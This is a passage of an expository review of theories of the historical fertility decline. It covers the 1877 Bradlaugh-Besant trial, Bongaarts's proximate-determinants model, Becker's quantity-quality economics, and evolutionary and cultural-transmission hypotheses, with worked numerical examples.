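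Their results show when births fell but do not show whether couples stopped having children or spaced them out, so the spread of low fertility from France is only indirect evidence for the spread of target planning.

It is less clear why fertility declined first in France. The economist Guillaume Blanc, whose 2024 study Vogl summarizes, found that it declined earliest in the départements that had secularized earliest. The Catholic Church condemned withdrawal, the main method available, so its loss of authority would have removed a prohibition without introducing a new technique. But secular départements may have differed from devout ones in other ways, and the Revolution also changed inheritance law, which gave some parents a material reason to have fewer heirs.

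### The trial of 1877

The birth rate in England and Wales suddenly began to fall in 1877, in urban and rural areas of every region at the same time. Schooling and wages rarely change so suddenly. In *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, Beach and Hanlon (2021) attribute the change to a trial in London that year.

The defendants, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, were activists who had republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, an American doctor's book on birth control, to provoke a prosecution. The book had been on sale in England since 1834 and had attracted little notice. The jury convicted them, but a higher court overturned the verdict on a technicality the next year. By then, newspapers across the country had reported their arguments at length. Besant's own book on birth control had sold 175,000 copies by 1891.

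If news of the trial changed behaviour, it should have done so wherever people followed British affairs. Beach and Hanlon tested this first in Canada. English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians lived under the same laws and often in the same counties. The English-language press covered the trial, but a search of Quebec's French-language newspapers from the late 1870s found no mention of it. Before 1877 the two groups had similar fertility. Afterwards, births fell by 12 to 13 percent in a county of entirely British origin relative to one of entirely French origin.

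When Beach and Hanlon compared individual women within the same county, the effect was smaller, at about 5 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of British origin, or 4 percent. This is partly because the comparison misses children who lived apart from their mothers. It also removes any influence that British families had on their French neighbours. Among married daughters of British immigrants in the United States, births fell by 2.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 women relative to the daughters of other European immigrants. In South Africa's Cape Colony, fertility also fell more where a larger share of the white population was British, though that result depends somewhat on how much weight populous areas are given.

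French Canadians shared a language with the French, who had pioneered small families, but they still had large ones. Beach and Hanlon speculate that Quebec missed the change because Britain had taken it from France before the Revolution and because the Church there remained strong. A common language evidently helped new attitudes spread only where people were in contact with those who held them.

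These comparisons show a change in British populations around 1877 but do not show that the trial caused it. To test that, Beach and Hanlon compared English and Welsh districts where a newspaper had opened shortly before the trial with districts where one opened shortly after. The two sets of districts should have been much alike, except that the first had an extra newspaper to report the case. Over the next five years, each extra newspaper was associated with 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age, a drop of about 2 percent. When they repeated the comparison for other years, they found a difference only around the time of the trial.

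This is unusually direct evidence that an argument about birth control can reduce births, but the estimate comes from only 98 districts. Those with the early newspapers also had more established ones, and Beach and Hanlon had to adjust for this. The difference between the districts was no longer statistically significant after 1882, perhaps because the new attitudes had reached the places with less coverage by then. The 2 percent difference also does not measure how much of the national fall the trial caused, since people in every district heard something about it.

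Part of the effect came from changes in marriage. Marriages became about 2 percent less common in the more exposed districts, and Beach and Hanlon calculate that later marriage could account for at most 30 to 40 percent of the fall in births. The rest reflects married couples deliberately limiting births, either by stopping earlier or by spacing their children further apart.

Newspapers argued over whether married couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families. They did not describe contraceptive methods, although the pamphlets that followed the trial did. This coverage supports reading Coale's "conscious choice" as permission, as does Blanc's finding about secularization. The longer historical record also fits this reading. Kohler (2010) writes in *Fertility Trends and Implications* that modern theories of fertility start from the premise that the idea of birth control was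 rarely absent, even in historical societies. Plato, for example, discussed ways to limit births when a city had too many.

Beach and Hanlon think that economic changes had already given British couples strong reasons to want fewer children, but that Victorian norms had held them back. If they are right, the trial helped couples act on a wish they already had. That explains why births fell in 1877 rather than, say, 1890, but not why couples wanted smaller families.

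Norms have had similar effects in recent times. Television programmes featuring small families reached different parts of Brazil at different times, and Vogl reports that they hastened the fall in births as they arrived. A papal visit promoting large families slowed it. Brazil's economic development also strongly predicted the fall in births.

### The route and the cause

For the past half-century, surveys have made it possible to measure contraception directly and estimate its effect on births. The standard method is a model that John Bongaarts published in 1978 and revised in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants* (Bongaarts, 2015). A proximate determinant is a behaviour or biological condition that affects births directly, such as contraceptive use. Income, schooling and beliefs can affect births only by changing one of these. The model has four of them:

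TFR = C_m × C_c × C_i × C_a × TF

TFR is the total fertility rate, and TF is the biological maximum, usually around 15 births. Each index runs from 1 (no effect) to 0 (no births). C_m reflects the share of women who are sexually active or in a union, C_c contraception, C_i infertility after a birth, and C_a abortion.

Most of the data for these indices come from surveys. If i is the average number of months for which breastfeeding or abstinence prevents conception after a birth, then C_i = 20 / (18.5 + i). The contraception index is 1 when no one uses contraception, and it falls as more sexually active women use a method and as the methods they use become more effective. In the 2015 revision, Bongaarts stopped counting contraception used by women who were temporarily infertile after a birth. He also began to count sexual activity outside marriage, which raised Namibia's C_m from 0.30 to 0.74.

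His figures for Colombia in 2010 show how the model works:

| | Index | Births per woman so far |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint (TF) | – | 14.1 |
| Sexual exposure (C_m) | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Infertility after birth (C_i) | 0.72 | 6.6 |
| Abortion (C_a) | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| Contraception (C_c) | 0.40 | 2.2 |

The published fertility rate is 2.1, and the small gap comes from rounding. The match doesn't test the model, because Bongaarts calculated each country's TF by dividing its actual fertility rate by the four indices. A fairer test is to give every country the same TF, the average of 15.4. The model then predicts 2.3 births for Colombia. Across 36 countries, its errors average close to zero, but the error for a single country is typically around 0.6 births. The abortion index is the least certain, because Bongaarts had to use regional abortion rates for almost every country.

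Contraception is by far the strongest restraint in Colombia. In Chad in 2004, where women had 6.3 births on average, the contraception index was 0.98. Infertility after birth, with an index of 0.56 in Chad, restrained births more there than in Colombia, because breastfeeding and abstinence after a birth become less common as countries go through the transition. Contraception has to offset that loss before it can reduce fertility.

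The table's figure of 3.2 births prevented by contraception per Colombian woman depends on the order of the rows. If contraception were in the top row, it would appear to prevent 8.5 births, cutting the total from 14.1 to 5.6. Ortega and Sánchez Páez also object, in *The Proximate Determinants of Fertility*, that the model calculates contraception's effect from how many people use it and from outside assumptions, rather than estimating it from the birth data.

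Better estimates would still not show what caused the decline. Every influence on births acts through a proximate determinant, so a complete and accurate set of these determinants would account for all the variation in fertility, whatever started the decline. Kohler makes the same criticism when he writes that such frameworks do not explain where the social and cultural limits on fertility come from or how they change.

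The contraception index shows that most of the difference between Colombia's fertility and Chad's came about through deliberate acts, but it doesn't show why couples acted. Colombia's index would be 0.40 whether couples had come to want two children because school had become expensive, had wanted two all along and could at last get the pill, or had been persuaded by a television serial that small families were respectable. Like the overall share of couples who use contraception, the index also combines couples planning for a target number of children with couples avoiding a birth without a target.

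## The view that the costs and returns of children changed

A trial or a village's secularism can help explain when couples began to limit births, but economists have mostly asked why smaller families came to suit them. Their answer is that children began to cost more or to bring in less. According to Guinnane, nearly all economic work on fertility starts from a model that the American economist Gary Becker first published in 1960. Becker analysed the number of children as economists analyse anything else a household spends money on.

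People buy more of most things they like when they grow richer, but since birth rates began to fall, richer families have tended to have fewer children. To reconcile this with his model, Becker argued that children take up their parents' time as well as money, and that this time is worth more in families with high wages. He later added that parents can spend money on having more children or on doing more for each one.

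### Number of children against spending per child

In the fuller version of the model, parents care about the number of children n, about the "quality" q of each child, which usually means health or schooling, and about everything else they consume, Z. Their income I has to cover all of it:

p_n × n + p_q × q + p_c × n × q + p_z × Z = I

Here p_n is the cost of a child before any schooling, such as pregnancy and delivery, and p_q is the cost of things that children can share, such as books. The cost of one more unit of schooling for one child is p_c, and p_z is the price of other goods. The model's distinctive results come from the term that multiplies n by q. Parents who school their children well pay more for an extra child, and parents with many children pay more to improve every child's schooling. Choosing to have slightly fewer children therefore makes schooling cheaper, which encourages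 the family to have fewer still.

Suppose that Marie and Jean, the farming couple, could each earn 60 a year by working full time. Each child takes up a tenth of Marie's working time, worth 6, and they also pay for schooling. To keep the sums short, ignore shared costs and let their satisfaction be ln n + b × ln q + ln Z, where b is the weight they give to schooling. If k is the cost of a child before schooling, the best they can do is

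q = k × b / (1 − b) and n = I × (1 − b) / (2k)

| Situation | Children | Schooling per child |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (b = 0.4) | 6 | 4 |
| Schooling matters more (b = 0.7) | 3 | 14 |
| Marie's wage doubles | 4.5 | 8 |
| Jean's wage doubles | 9 | 4 |
| Each child earns 2 a year | 9 | 2.7 |

When schooling matters more, the couple have half as many children but still spend 60 a year on them, counting Marie's lost earnings. A rise in Jean's wage only adds income, so they have more children. A rise in Marie's wage also adds income, but it doubles the cost of each child. The higher cost has the stronger effect, so they have fewer children.

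Schooling paid in the nineteenth century. Guinnane cites an estimate that becoming literate in Victorian Britain cost about £4 and raised a worker's lifetime earnings by over £200, both in present value. The main obstacle for poor families was the wages a child lost by going to school.

Two natural experiments support the trade-off between the number of children and their schooling. In mid-nineteenth-century Prussia, districts where more children went to school had lower fertility. In the American South, a campaign in the 1910s rid many children of intestinal worms, which made their schooling more productive, and enrolment rose while births fell. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, put the fall in fertility at roughly 20 percent in both cases, after a very large increase in schooling. But free primary education in sub-Saharan Africa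 in recent decades reduced fertility by only about 0.1 children per woman, or 4 percent.

### Mothers' wages and children's work

A woman who spun yarn at home could look after a child while she worked, which was not possible in a textile factory. Factory work therefore raised the opportunity cost of a child, meaning the earnings a mother gives up to raise one.

It is hard to show that women's paid work reduced births, because women who want few children may also look for paid work. In 1985 the economist T. Paul Schultz addressed this problem by using changes in the price of butter. Swedish women did much of the dairy work, so when the international price of butter rose, their wages rose relative to men's. Swedish couples' wishes about family size could hardly have affected that price. Schultz compared Swedish counties between 1860 and 1910 and found that the ratio of women's to men's wages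 explained about a quarter of the fall in fertility.

A quarter is a large share for one cause, but the period ends before most of Sweden's departure from genetic fitness. Eckstein, Mira and Wolpin fitted a different model to a much longer period in *A Quantitative Analysis of Swedish Fertility Dynamics 1751-1990*. In their results, falling child mortality matters most.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. In Sweden, Britain and the United States, few married women moved into paid work during the nineteenth century. Their numbers rose sharply only in the middle of the twentieth, long after births had begun to fall. In England, family budgets suggest that about 65 percent of wives had paid work between 1787 and 1815, and that share may even have fallen by the late nineteenth century. But old censuses counted wives' work badly and might leave out the work of a farmer's wife who made butter,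 so this objection weakens the theory without refuting it.

Children's own earnings changed too. In the 1830s half the workers in English cotton mills were under 18. Parliament began to restrict children's factory work in 1833, though at first it only limited children aged 9 to 12 to 48 hours a week. Such laws did little about work on farms or at home, and some historians think governments passed them once industry no longer needed children.

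Better evidence on farm work comes from the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton and began to spread through the American South in the 1890s. It made farming less profitable, which reduced the value of children's farm work. Vogl reports that households left agriculture and had fewer children. Gobbi and colleagues report that in Ager, Herz and Brueckner (2020), families that switched to manufacturing had about 0.25 fewer children than those that stayed in farming. Families couldn't control the beetle's arrival, but they did choose whether to leave farming, so those who left may have differed in other ways from those who stayed.

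### Land and heirs

France is the hardest case for theories that explain falling birth rates by industrialization, because its birth rate fell first even though it industrialized late. But the Revolution changed the consequences of having another child for families who owned land.

France had 141 local inheritance customs and laws before 1793. Some allowed parents to leave the farm to one heir, and others made them divide it. The revolutionary government then imposed equal division among sons and daughters everywhere. If a family needs at least five hectares to live on, a farm of twelve can support two heirs with six hectares each, but not three, who would get only four each. Under the old single-heir rule, the farm stayed whole regardless of the number of children, and the heir's brothers and sisters could stay on as labourers.

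The social scientist Frédéric Le Play argued in 1875 that the new law had helped to shrink French families. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi tested his idea in *Revolutionary Transition* (2026) and estimated that the reforms reduced completed fertility by 0.5 children per woman. They compared women who were past childbearing in 1793 with women who still had fertile years ahead, both in places where the law changed the rules and in places that already divided land equally (design described in an earlier version, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2023).

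Among the older women, those in single-heir areas had an average of 2.9 children and those in equal-division areas had 2.2. Fertility was falling slowly in both, and the gap between them stayed the same until the reform. Among women born after 1790, it had disappeared. A comparison of women born just either side of the old legal borders gave similar results.

The spread of secular attitudes probably doesn't explain the closing gap. Gay and colleagues measured religious observance by how many couples married during Lent and Advent, when the Church did not perform weddings, and found little difference between the two kinds of area. But the reform can't explain the slow decline before 1793 or the low fertility of places that had always divided their land.

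### Support in old age

In places without pensions or safe ways to save, parents may rely on their children when they can no longer work. A state pension then removes one reason to have a large family.

Brazil put rural pensions on the same terms as urban ones in 1991, and Namibia extended its social pensions in the 1990s. Danzer and Zyska (2023) studied the effect on births in Brazil, and Rossi and Godard (2022) studied it in Namibia. Gobbi and colleagues put the reductions in fertility at about 1 to 1.3 children, several times the effect of leaving cotton farming.

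Old-age support probably mattered less in the first declines. For centuries, the children of English farm labourers had left home in their early to mid teens, and the best evidence suggests they had no further economic ties with their parents. France and the United States, where births fell earliest, were late to introduce social insurance. The United States had no national scheme until 1935, by which time its fertility had dropped to about two births per woman.

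Parents can also lose their children's support without any change in the law. Guinnane describes a study of American states in 1840 by Sundstrom and David, who argued that children with good prospects off the farm could demand more in return for supporting their ageing parents. Fertility was lower in states with more non-farm work, and once Sundstrom and David allowed for this, the price of land made no difference.

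### Very low fertility

The economic theory explains differences between countries much better than changes within them. Gobbi and colleagues found that in 2010, schooling and income per person, taken separately, each accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in fertility across countries. But changes in schooling, income and child mortality between 1960 and 2010 each accounted for at most 7 percent of the variation in how far fertility fell. Fertility fell further than economic progress would predict in much of Asia and Latin America, and less in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

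Gobbi and colleagues think that marriage and inheritance customs, health and social norms set upper and lower limits on family size, and that costs affect births only within those limits. Where custom gives a widow little of her husband's property, she may need children to support her, even if school fees are rising. Namibia strengthened widows' inheritance rights in 2008, and the annual birth rate fell by 24 percent, equivalent to about one child over a woman's life. Although the law changed an institution, its effect also fits Becker's economic approach, because it worked by changing what children were worth to their mothers.

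Claudia Goldin, who won the 2023 Nobel prize in economics for her work on women in the labour market, has a different explanation for birth rates far below replacement. In Goldin (2025), *The Downside of Fertility*, the central problem is that a woman cannot know before she has a child whether its father will do his share of the care. If he doesn't, a woman with a degree has to give up her well-paid job for a worse one. Let w be the lower wage, W the higher wage, K the value she places on having a child, and p the proportion of men who turn out to be dependable. In Goldin's model she has a child only if

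p > 1 − K / (W − w)

If a career pays 50,000 more than the alternative and a woman values a child at 20,000, she will have one only if more than 60 percent of men are dependable. If the career premium rises to 100,000, the threshold becomes 80 percent. Better jobs for women therefore reduce births unless more men become dependable or childcare can replace an unreliable father.

In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, Goldin (2024) argues that the countries where fertility has fallen below 1.3 children per woman are those that grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation, while their citizens' beliefs about family life changed more slowly. She argues that men in these countries were slow to change. Other economists put more weight on housing costs or on competition between parents over education.

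Her model concerns whether women have a child at all, so it covers only part of the decline. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that childlessness and smaller families among parents have both reduced the number of children women have over their lifetimes.

### Optimizing parents and planning parents

In Becker's model, parents consider every combination of family size and schooling they can afford and choose the best. Taken literally, this would be target planning. But economists who use the model need only claim that births change as they would if parents chose this way, and they can test this claim by checking whether births respond to prices.

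Births can respond to prices even if families don't choose how many children to have. Suppose families have 60 to spend on children, who cost 10 each, and are equally likely to have any number they can afford, from zero to six. They average three. If the cost rises to 15, they can afford at most four, and the average drops to two. Becker himself made this point about demand in general in 1962, showing that even households that choose at random show the textbook response to a tighter budget.

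In England, births rose and fell with real wages until the early nineteenth century, largely because couples waited to marry until they could support a household. Hard times therefore reduced births without couples intending to limit them.

Some of the evidence for the economic view therefore does not show whether couples planned to have fewer children. When textile mills opened in South Carolina between 1880 and 1900, fertility nearby fell by about 11 percent, but a study that Guinnane cites traced this to the movement of couples who already had small families. The boll weevil result could also have arisen without planning, because a family that left a cotton farm for a mill town entered a place with different customs, where its members might marry later.

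Later marriage cannot fully explain the butter study, because higher wages for women reduced births at almost every age. Eckstein and colleagues found that about 80 percent of Sweden's long decline came from fewer births to women over 30, whereas later marriage mainly removes births to younger women. In the earlier table of birth rates by age, 83 percent of the fall comes after 30 if couples stop having children, and 51 percent if they only leave longer gaps between births. The contrast would be smaller in Sweden, where women married late and had many of their children after 30. Even so, many Swedish wives were probably avoiding births on purpose. They need not have had a number of children in mind, since a wife who could earn good money from butter one year had a reason to put off a pregnancy that year.

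Inheritance and pensions give the strongest evidence of explicit planning because their consequences arrive so late. A couple of 25 who have fewer children because the farm will one day be divided, or because the state will support them at 70, cannot have learned those consequences from their own experience. They have to imagine distant futures and compare them. Custom could eventually produce the same behaviour if families that divided their land too finely were ruined and others copied those that survived, but the French gap closed within about a generation.

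In both cases, the effect on fertility could have come about in another way. A daughter with her own land could afford to marry later, and Gay and colleagues found that giving daughters the right to inherit had a similar effect on fertility to ending the single-heir rule. Pensions also bring money into households where several generations live together, which can change family life in other ways. A couple can also decide that another child isn't worth having without ever choosing how many children they want in total.

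The contraceptive pill made that kind of decision much easier. Goldin reports that 28 percent of American women graduates born in 1955 never had a child. They had put off births on purpose, often for a career, but Goldin suspects that some miscalculated and waited too long to be able to have children. Among women graduates born in 1974, who could learn from the older women's experience, the share fell to 17.5 percent.

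## The view that evolved drives and status competition met a new environment

Women who delay having children for a career must want the career badly, and parents who stop at two so they can pay school fees must care a lot about schooling. Economists usually take these desires as given. Evolutionary researchers ask where they came from, because natural selection should have produced people who use extra wealth to have more descendants, and people in rich countries don't.

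*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) compares twelve evolutionary hypotheses about the fall in births and distinguishes three broad approaches. Evolutionary psychologists mostly treat low fertility as an evolutionary mismatch, in which a drive that served fitness in past environments no longer does so in a new one. Human behavioural ecologists study families much as biologists study clutch sizes in birds, looking for trade-offs that might make a small family the better choice. Researchers in cultural evolution study how people learn from one another and how a habit can spread by imitation even if those who adopt it leave fewer children.

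Six of the twelve hypotheses bear most directly on planning:

| Hypothesis | What people inherited | What changed around them |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Drives for sex and status, but none for a particular family size | Abundant resources and effective contraception |
| Embodied capital | A tendency to invest in skills | Wage labour that rewards schooling with no clear limit |
| Inherited wealth | A tendency to build up wealth or status | Far more opportunity to create wealth and compete for it |
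| Prestigious positions | A drive for prestige | Stiffer competition for a few top positions |
| Copying the successful | A tendency to imitate people of high standing | High-status people who gave up children to keep their positions |
| Advice from relatives | A tendency to encourage relatives to have children | Wider social networks that contain fewer relatives |

In all six cases, the inherited drive stayed the same while the surroundings changed. But in the last two, the surroundings include other people's example and advice, so what people learn to want can change within a generation. A grandmother could grow up wanting six children and her granddaughter only one, even if both were born with the same tendencies.

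### Sex and status without births

Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour to illustrate mismatch. It describes evolved psychological mechanisms as if–then rules that respond to cues. A male beetle recognizes a female by her colour, gloss and texture, and this rule worked well until people began leaving behind bottles that exaggerate all three.

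According to the mismatch hypothesis, people inherited strong desires for sex and status but no comparable desire for a certain number of children. Their ancestors did not need one, because sex led to births and status helped them raise families. Once contraception separated sex from birth, people could satisfy the old desires without having children. On this view, they resemble an agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors because every door in its mazes was red.

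If men strive for status because it once brought them more children, one might expect high-status men to have more children today. In many traditional societies, richer men do. Daniel Vining pointed out in 1986 that this relationship seemed to have disappeared or reversed in modern societies, and called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution.

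American records mostly support Vining. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, cite research showing that richer American men have had fewer children in almost every generation since the early nineteenth century. In recent generations, a doubling of income has been associated with about 13 percent fewer children. But South Korea has the opposite pattern. Among women born between 1970 and 1975, those in the poorest fifth of families averaged 1.80 children and those in the richest fifth averaged 2.03.

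The reversal may also come partly from combining different groups. Suppose poorer manual workers average 2.4 children and richer ones 2.6, while poorer lawyers average 1.5 and richer ones 1.7. Within each occupation, richer people have more children, but lawyers earn more than manual workers, so in the combined figures richer people have fewer. Colleran notes that some behavioural ecologists think real populations work this way, with people competing mainly against others in their own social class.

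In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) found no correlation between status and number of children among the French-Canadian men he studied. He then used how often each man had sex to estimate his potential fertility, roughly the number of conceptions he might have caused without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62 percent of the variation in this estimate. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have many more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it.

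Monogamy limits how many pregnancies a man can cause by having sex more often. Suppose each act of intercourse has a 3 percent chance of causing a pregnancy, and each woman can conceive only once a year. A man who has sex a hundred times in a year with one woman can expect 0.95 pregnancies. If he instead has sex 25 times with each of four women, he can expect 2.1.

These results suggest that the drive for status still brings men more sex, as the mismatch hypothesis requires, but they do not explain why average births fell. If one man has four partners, other men may have fewer, and the four women could have as many children with four different fathers. Monogamous marriage was also the rule in Europe for centuries before births declined.

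The hypothesis doesn't fit the first declines in birth rates well. Couples then relied on withdrawal and abstinence, which limit sex or make it less satisfying, so a drive for sex should have worked against both. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, add that birth rates are still high in parts of Africa where women can get modern contraception. It is also too simple to say that people evolved to want sex but not children, since the !Kung women who called God cruel for sending so few babies were hunter-gatherers.

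People also still have to plan if the mismatch hypothesis is right. A couple who want sex without a pregnancy have to compare the likely results of using a contraceptive and not using one, and then remember to use it. They are at least planning to avoid a pregnancy, even if they have no target family size. The hypothesis can explain why people feel so little resistance to such plans. A person who plans to skip meals soon gets hungry, but on this view no equally strong urge drives a couple with two children to have a third.

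Colleran sets this view aside because evolutionary psychologists have done almost no theoretical work applying it to fertility decline. Without a model, it is hard to say when births should have fallen, or how far.

### Investing in children

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan gives a larger role to parents' concern for their children's prospects. His theory is about embodied capital, meaning a person's skill, strength and knowledge. Human foragers depend on skills that take many years to learn. Skilled foragers brought home more food, which helped to support more births, so selection would have favoured parents who invested in their children's abilities.

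In a wage economy, skill brings in money rather than food, and it is much less closely tied to a mother's physical ability to bear children. Schooling can also keep paying off for many years, so parents have no obvious point at which to stop investing in one child and have another. Like Becker's model, Kaplan's theory includes a trade-off between the number of children and their schooling. It adds an account of why parents care about schooling and how that concern could once have raised fitness but now lower it.

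Growing up in a large family had a disadvantage even before modern schooling. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, found that among Icelanders born between 1700 and 1919, each extra sibling reduced a person's own number of children by about 0.07. That reduction is far too small to offset the grandchildren an extra child would bring.

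Ruth Mace, another anthropologist, has modelled families who pass on wealth. If a herder has 60 camels and each son needs 10 to marry, he has enough for six sons. If other families begin to give their sons 20 camels, and brides' parents come to expect it, he has enough for only three. His wealth and his wish for married sons have not changed, but competition has doubled the price of each marriage. Colleran reports that in models of this kind, higher costs of marriage and of raising children can make the best number of children very low.

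These hypotheses leave open how much parents plan. Like economists who use Becker's model, behavioural ecologists often test whether behaviour fits the costs and benefits without asking what people are thinking. A bird can adjust its clutch to the food supply without counting eggs. The herder might decide at his wedding to have three sons, or he might follow a local rule that a man should not have another child until he can provide for the last one. Both could lead to the same family, although only the decision at the wedding is target planning.

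Contraception can be part of a plan to have more children. Alvergne and Stevens describe women in rural Gambia who use modern methods to recover between births so that their bodies will be fit for later pregnancies. Colleran reports that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users.

### Competition over schooling in South Korea

Parents who compete for status through their children can raise the cost of a child for everyone. South Korea, where the total fertility rate fell to 0.78 in 2022, is a likely example. About three-quarters of its schoolchildren receive private education outside school, many at institutes called hagwons that can stay open until midnight. Families spend an average of 9.2 percent of their income on each child's education.

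Kim and colleagues used curfews on the hagwons to test whether families affect one another's spending. Provinces introduced 10 p.m. or 11 p.m. closing times in different years. The curfews reduced spending mainly among richer families, whose children were more likely to attend late classes. If poorer families also spent less afterwards, they were probably responding to richer families' spending.

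When the richest 15 percent of families in a province cut their spending on private education by 10 percent, families in the lower half of the income distribution reduced the share of household expenditure they devoted to it by about half a percentage point, from an average of around 6 percent. But the estimate is uncertain, because it loses statistical significance once Kim and colleagues allow for changes that affected every province in the same year.

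They then built a model in which parents care about how their children compare with others. If parents have n children who each reach a level of human capital h, meaning earning ability, and the benchmark set by other people's children is H, the satisfaction they get from their children is

φ(n) × ln(h − χH)

The function φ(n) rises with the number of children, and χ measures the concern with status. If χ is zero, other families don't matter. Kim and colleagues set χ at 0.078 so that the model reproduces the effect they had measured from the curfews.

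Under the formula, competition puts more pressure on families who are behind. For a child at the benchmark level, a small gain in human capital is worth 1 / (1 − 0.078) = 1.085 times as much to the parents as it would be without competition. For a child at half the benchmark, it is worth 0.5 / (0.5 − 0.078) = 1.18 times as much. Parents respond by spending more on each child. This makes children more expensive, so some parents have fewer.

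Fertility in the model is 28 percent higher when the concern for status is removed, and childlessness in the poorest fifth of families falls from 5 percent to less than 1 percent. The model describes women born between 1970 and 1975, who had about 1.9 children on average, so the increase is roughly half a child per woman. The model does not explain how the country's fertility rate later fell below one child per woman.

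The 28 percent estimate also comes from a model, not from an observed change in births. The curfew evidence concerns parents of middle-school pupils. Most of these parents had finished having children, so the evidence could not show whether lower spending led to more births. The estimate rose from 15 percent in an April 2022 draft to 28 percent in the version published in 2024. Status competition probably reduces Korean births, but the exact figure is unreliable.

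The model also does not show that an evolved drive is responsible. Even if all people inherited a concern for status, that concern alone could not explain why fertility is so much lower in South Korea than in Italy. Kim and colleagues suggest that the competition may come from deeper sources, such as a grading system that ranks pupils against one another. In a second version of their model, parents compete for a limited number of university places instead of for status. The effects of policy on births are broadly similar in this version, although taxing education does little to raise births.

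Yong and colleagues connect this kind of competition to mismatch. They argue that people evolved in small groups of kin and now live among huge numbers of strangers, with greater inequality and constant exposure to exaggerated signs of other people's success. These conditions intensify competition and also make it seem more intense than it is. They list obsessive pursuit of status and social withdrawal as possible results, and say mismatch can help explain very low fertility, among other modern problems. Their paper is a conceptual review with no new measurements of fertility. They blame much of the mismatch on recent technology such as social media, so their account is better suited to explaining birth rates now than the decline that began in Sweden in 1880.

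Status competition and planning are compatible explanations. Parents in the Korean model choose how many children to have, from zero to three, before they know how able the children will be, and then decide how much schooling to buy. Taken literally, the model describes parents who plan their family size to satisfy an old desire for status. Real parents might instead sign up their first child for the same classes as the neighbours' children, find out what it costs, and put off a second child until it is too late.

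### Prestigious positions and imitation

In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that people can leave behind both children who carry their genes and others who adopt their values. A teacher may have no children but influence hundreds of pupils. Almost anyone can become a parent, but few people can become head of a company, and those who spend their twenties competing for such positions have less time for a family. The winners are unusually visible, so other people tend to learn from them.

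A calculation shows how values that reduce births can spread this way. Suppose half of adults care most about family and have three children each, while the other half care most about a career and have two. If children took their values only from their parents, 40 percent of the next generation would be career-minded. Suppose also that 80 percent of teachers are career-minded, because their long training left little time for children. If children take more than a quarter of their values from teachers, most of the next generation will be career-minded, even though career-minded parents had fewer children.

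More elaborate models give similar results. Colleran describes one by Kendal, Ihara and Feldman in which a preference for small families spreads despite strong natural selection against it, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to follow the old norm. In another, by Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman, groups with little education pick up the preference from better-educated neighbours. This would help explain why births often fell in neighbouring regions that shared a language, even when the regions where they fell later were less developed.

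The amount of planning depends on what people copy. A young woman might admire a childless lawyer, follow her example through years of training, and end up childless without having decided against children. Or she might notice that small families seem to help people succeed and decide to have one. The first case is unintended limitation, or a series of delays, and the second may be target planning. Colleran points out that researchers find it hard to tell these cases apart, because successful people's behaviour is useful both to someone weighing the costs of a family and to someone who simply imitates.

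Models of imitation usually assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they explain how small families spread better than how they began. The evidence on their spread is mixed. Alvergne and Stevens found no direct causal evidence that people adopted small families by copying prestigious people, and they took the slow early uptake of contraception in rural Ethiopia as a sign that such copying was not happening there. In rural Poland, where the decline was much further along, women's communities and social networks predicted their fertility and contraceptive use better than their individual circumstances did.

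More direct evidence comes from a study by Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea of Brazilian soap operas, which hastened the fall in births. A television signal can reach a town without changing its wages or school fees, so viewers evidently learned something from strangers on television. But the characters had attractive homes and clothes as well as small families. Viewers may have copied the family size itself, or they may have wanted the homes and clothes and had fewer children to afford them.

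Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, are hard to explain by evolved drives alone. They presumably inherited the same desires for sex and status as their neighbours and live in the same rich country, yet they have large families. They also keep much of their social life within the group and adopt outside technology selectively. Their example suggests that a new environment lowers births only where people's norms allow it.

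Such groups could eventually reverse the decline. In a model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, if children faithfully adopt their parents' preferences, the preference for large families eventually becomes the most common, because people who hold it raise more children. Low fertility persists in the model only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

### Advice from relatives

People gain fitness when a sister or daughter has a child, but not when a friend does. Lesley Newson and colleagues propose that people therefore speak slightly more favourably about having children when they talk to relatives. In a village where almost everyone is related, this bias can maintain the norm of large families. When people move to towns and spend their days with colleagues and classmates, they hear less of this encouragement, and the norm weakens over the generations.

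This hypothesis requires the least planning of the six. A mother can ask about grandchildren without calculating her genetic interest, and the norm can change without anyone intending it. Each couple may still plan the size of their family, but they hear different advice when they do.

Mathews and Sear (2013), in *Family and Fertility*, describe role-playing experiments in which Newson and colleagues asked people to give advice as a mother or as a friend. Those playing the mother gave advice more favourable to having children. This shows how people think mothers talk, which may not match what mothers actually say.

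Mathews and Sear then tested the effect of relatives on births in a British survey that followed women from 1992 to 2003. For mothers of one child, they recorded which people outside the household each woman felt closest to, how often she was in touch with them, and whether relatives looked after her child while she worked. Then they checked whether she had a second child between 9 and 27 months later. By starting at nine months, they left out women who were already pregnant and might have been seeing more of their families for that reason.

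Women with more close relatives whom they contacted on most days were more likely to have a second child, as were women whose relatives provided childcare. The two effects appeared to be independent. The effect of contact fits Newson's hypothesis, while the effect of childcare fits an older idea from the anthropologist Paul Turke, that relatives raise fertility by helping to bring up children. Turke's idea is closer to an economic explanation, because free childcare makes a child cheaper. However, women who want a large family may choose to stay close to their relatives, and the survey cannot fully rule this out.

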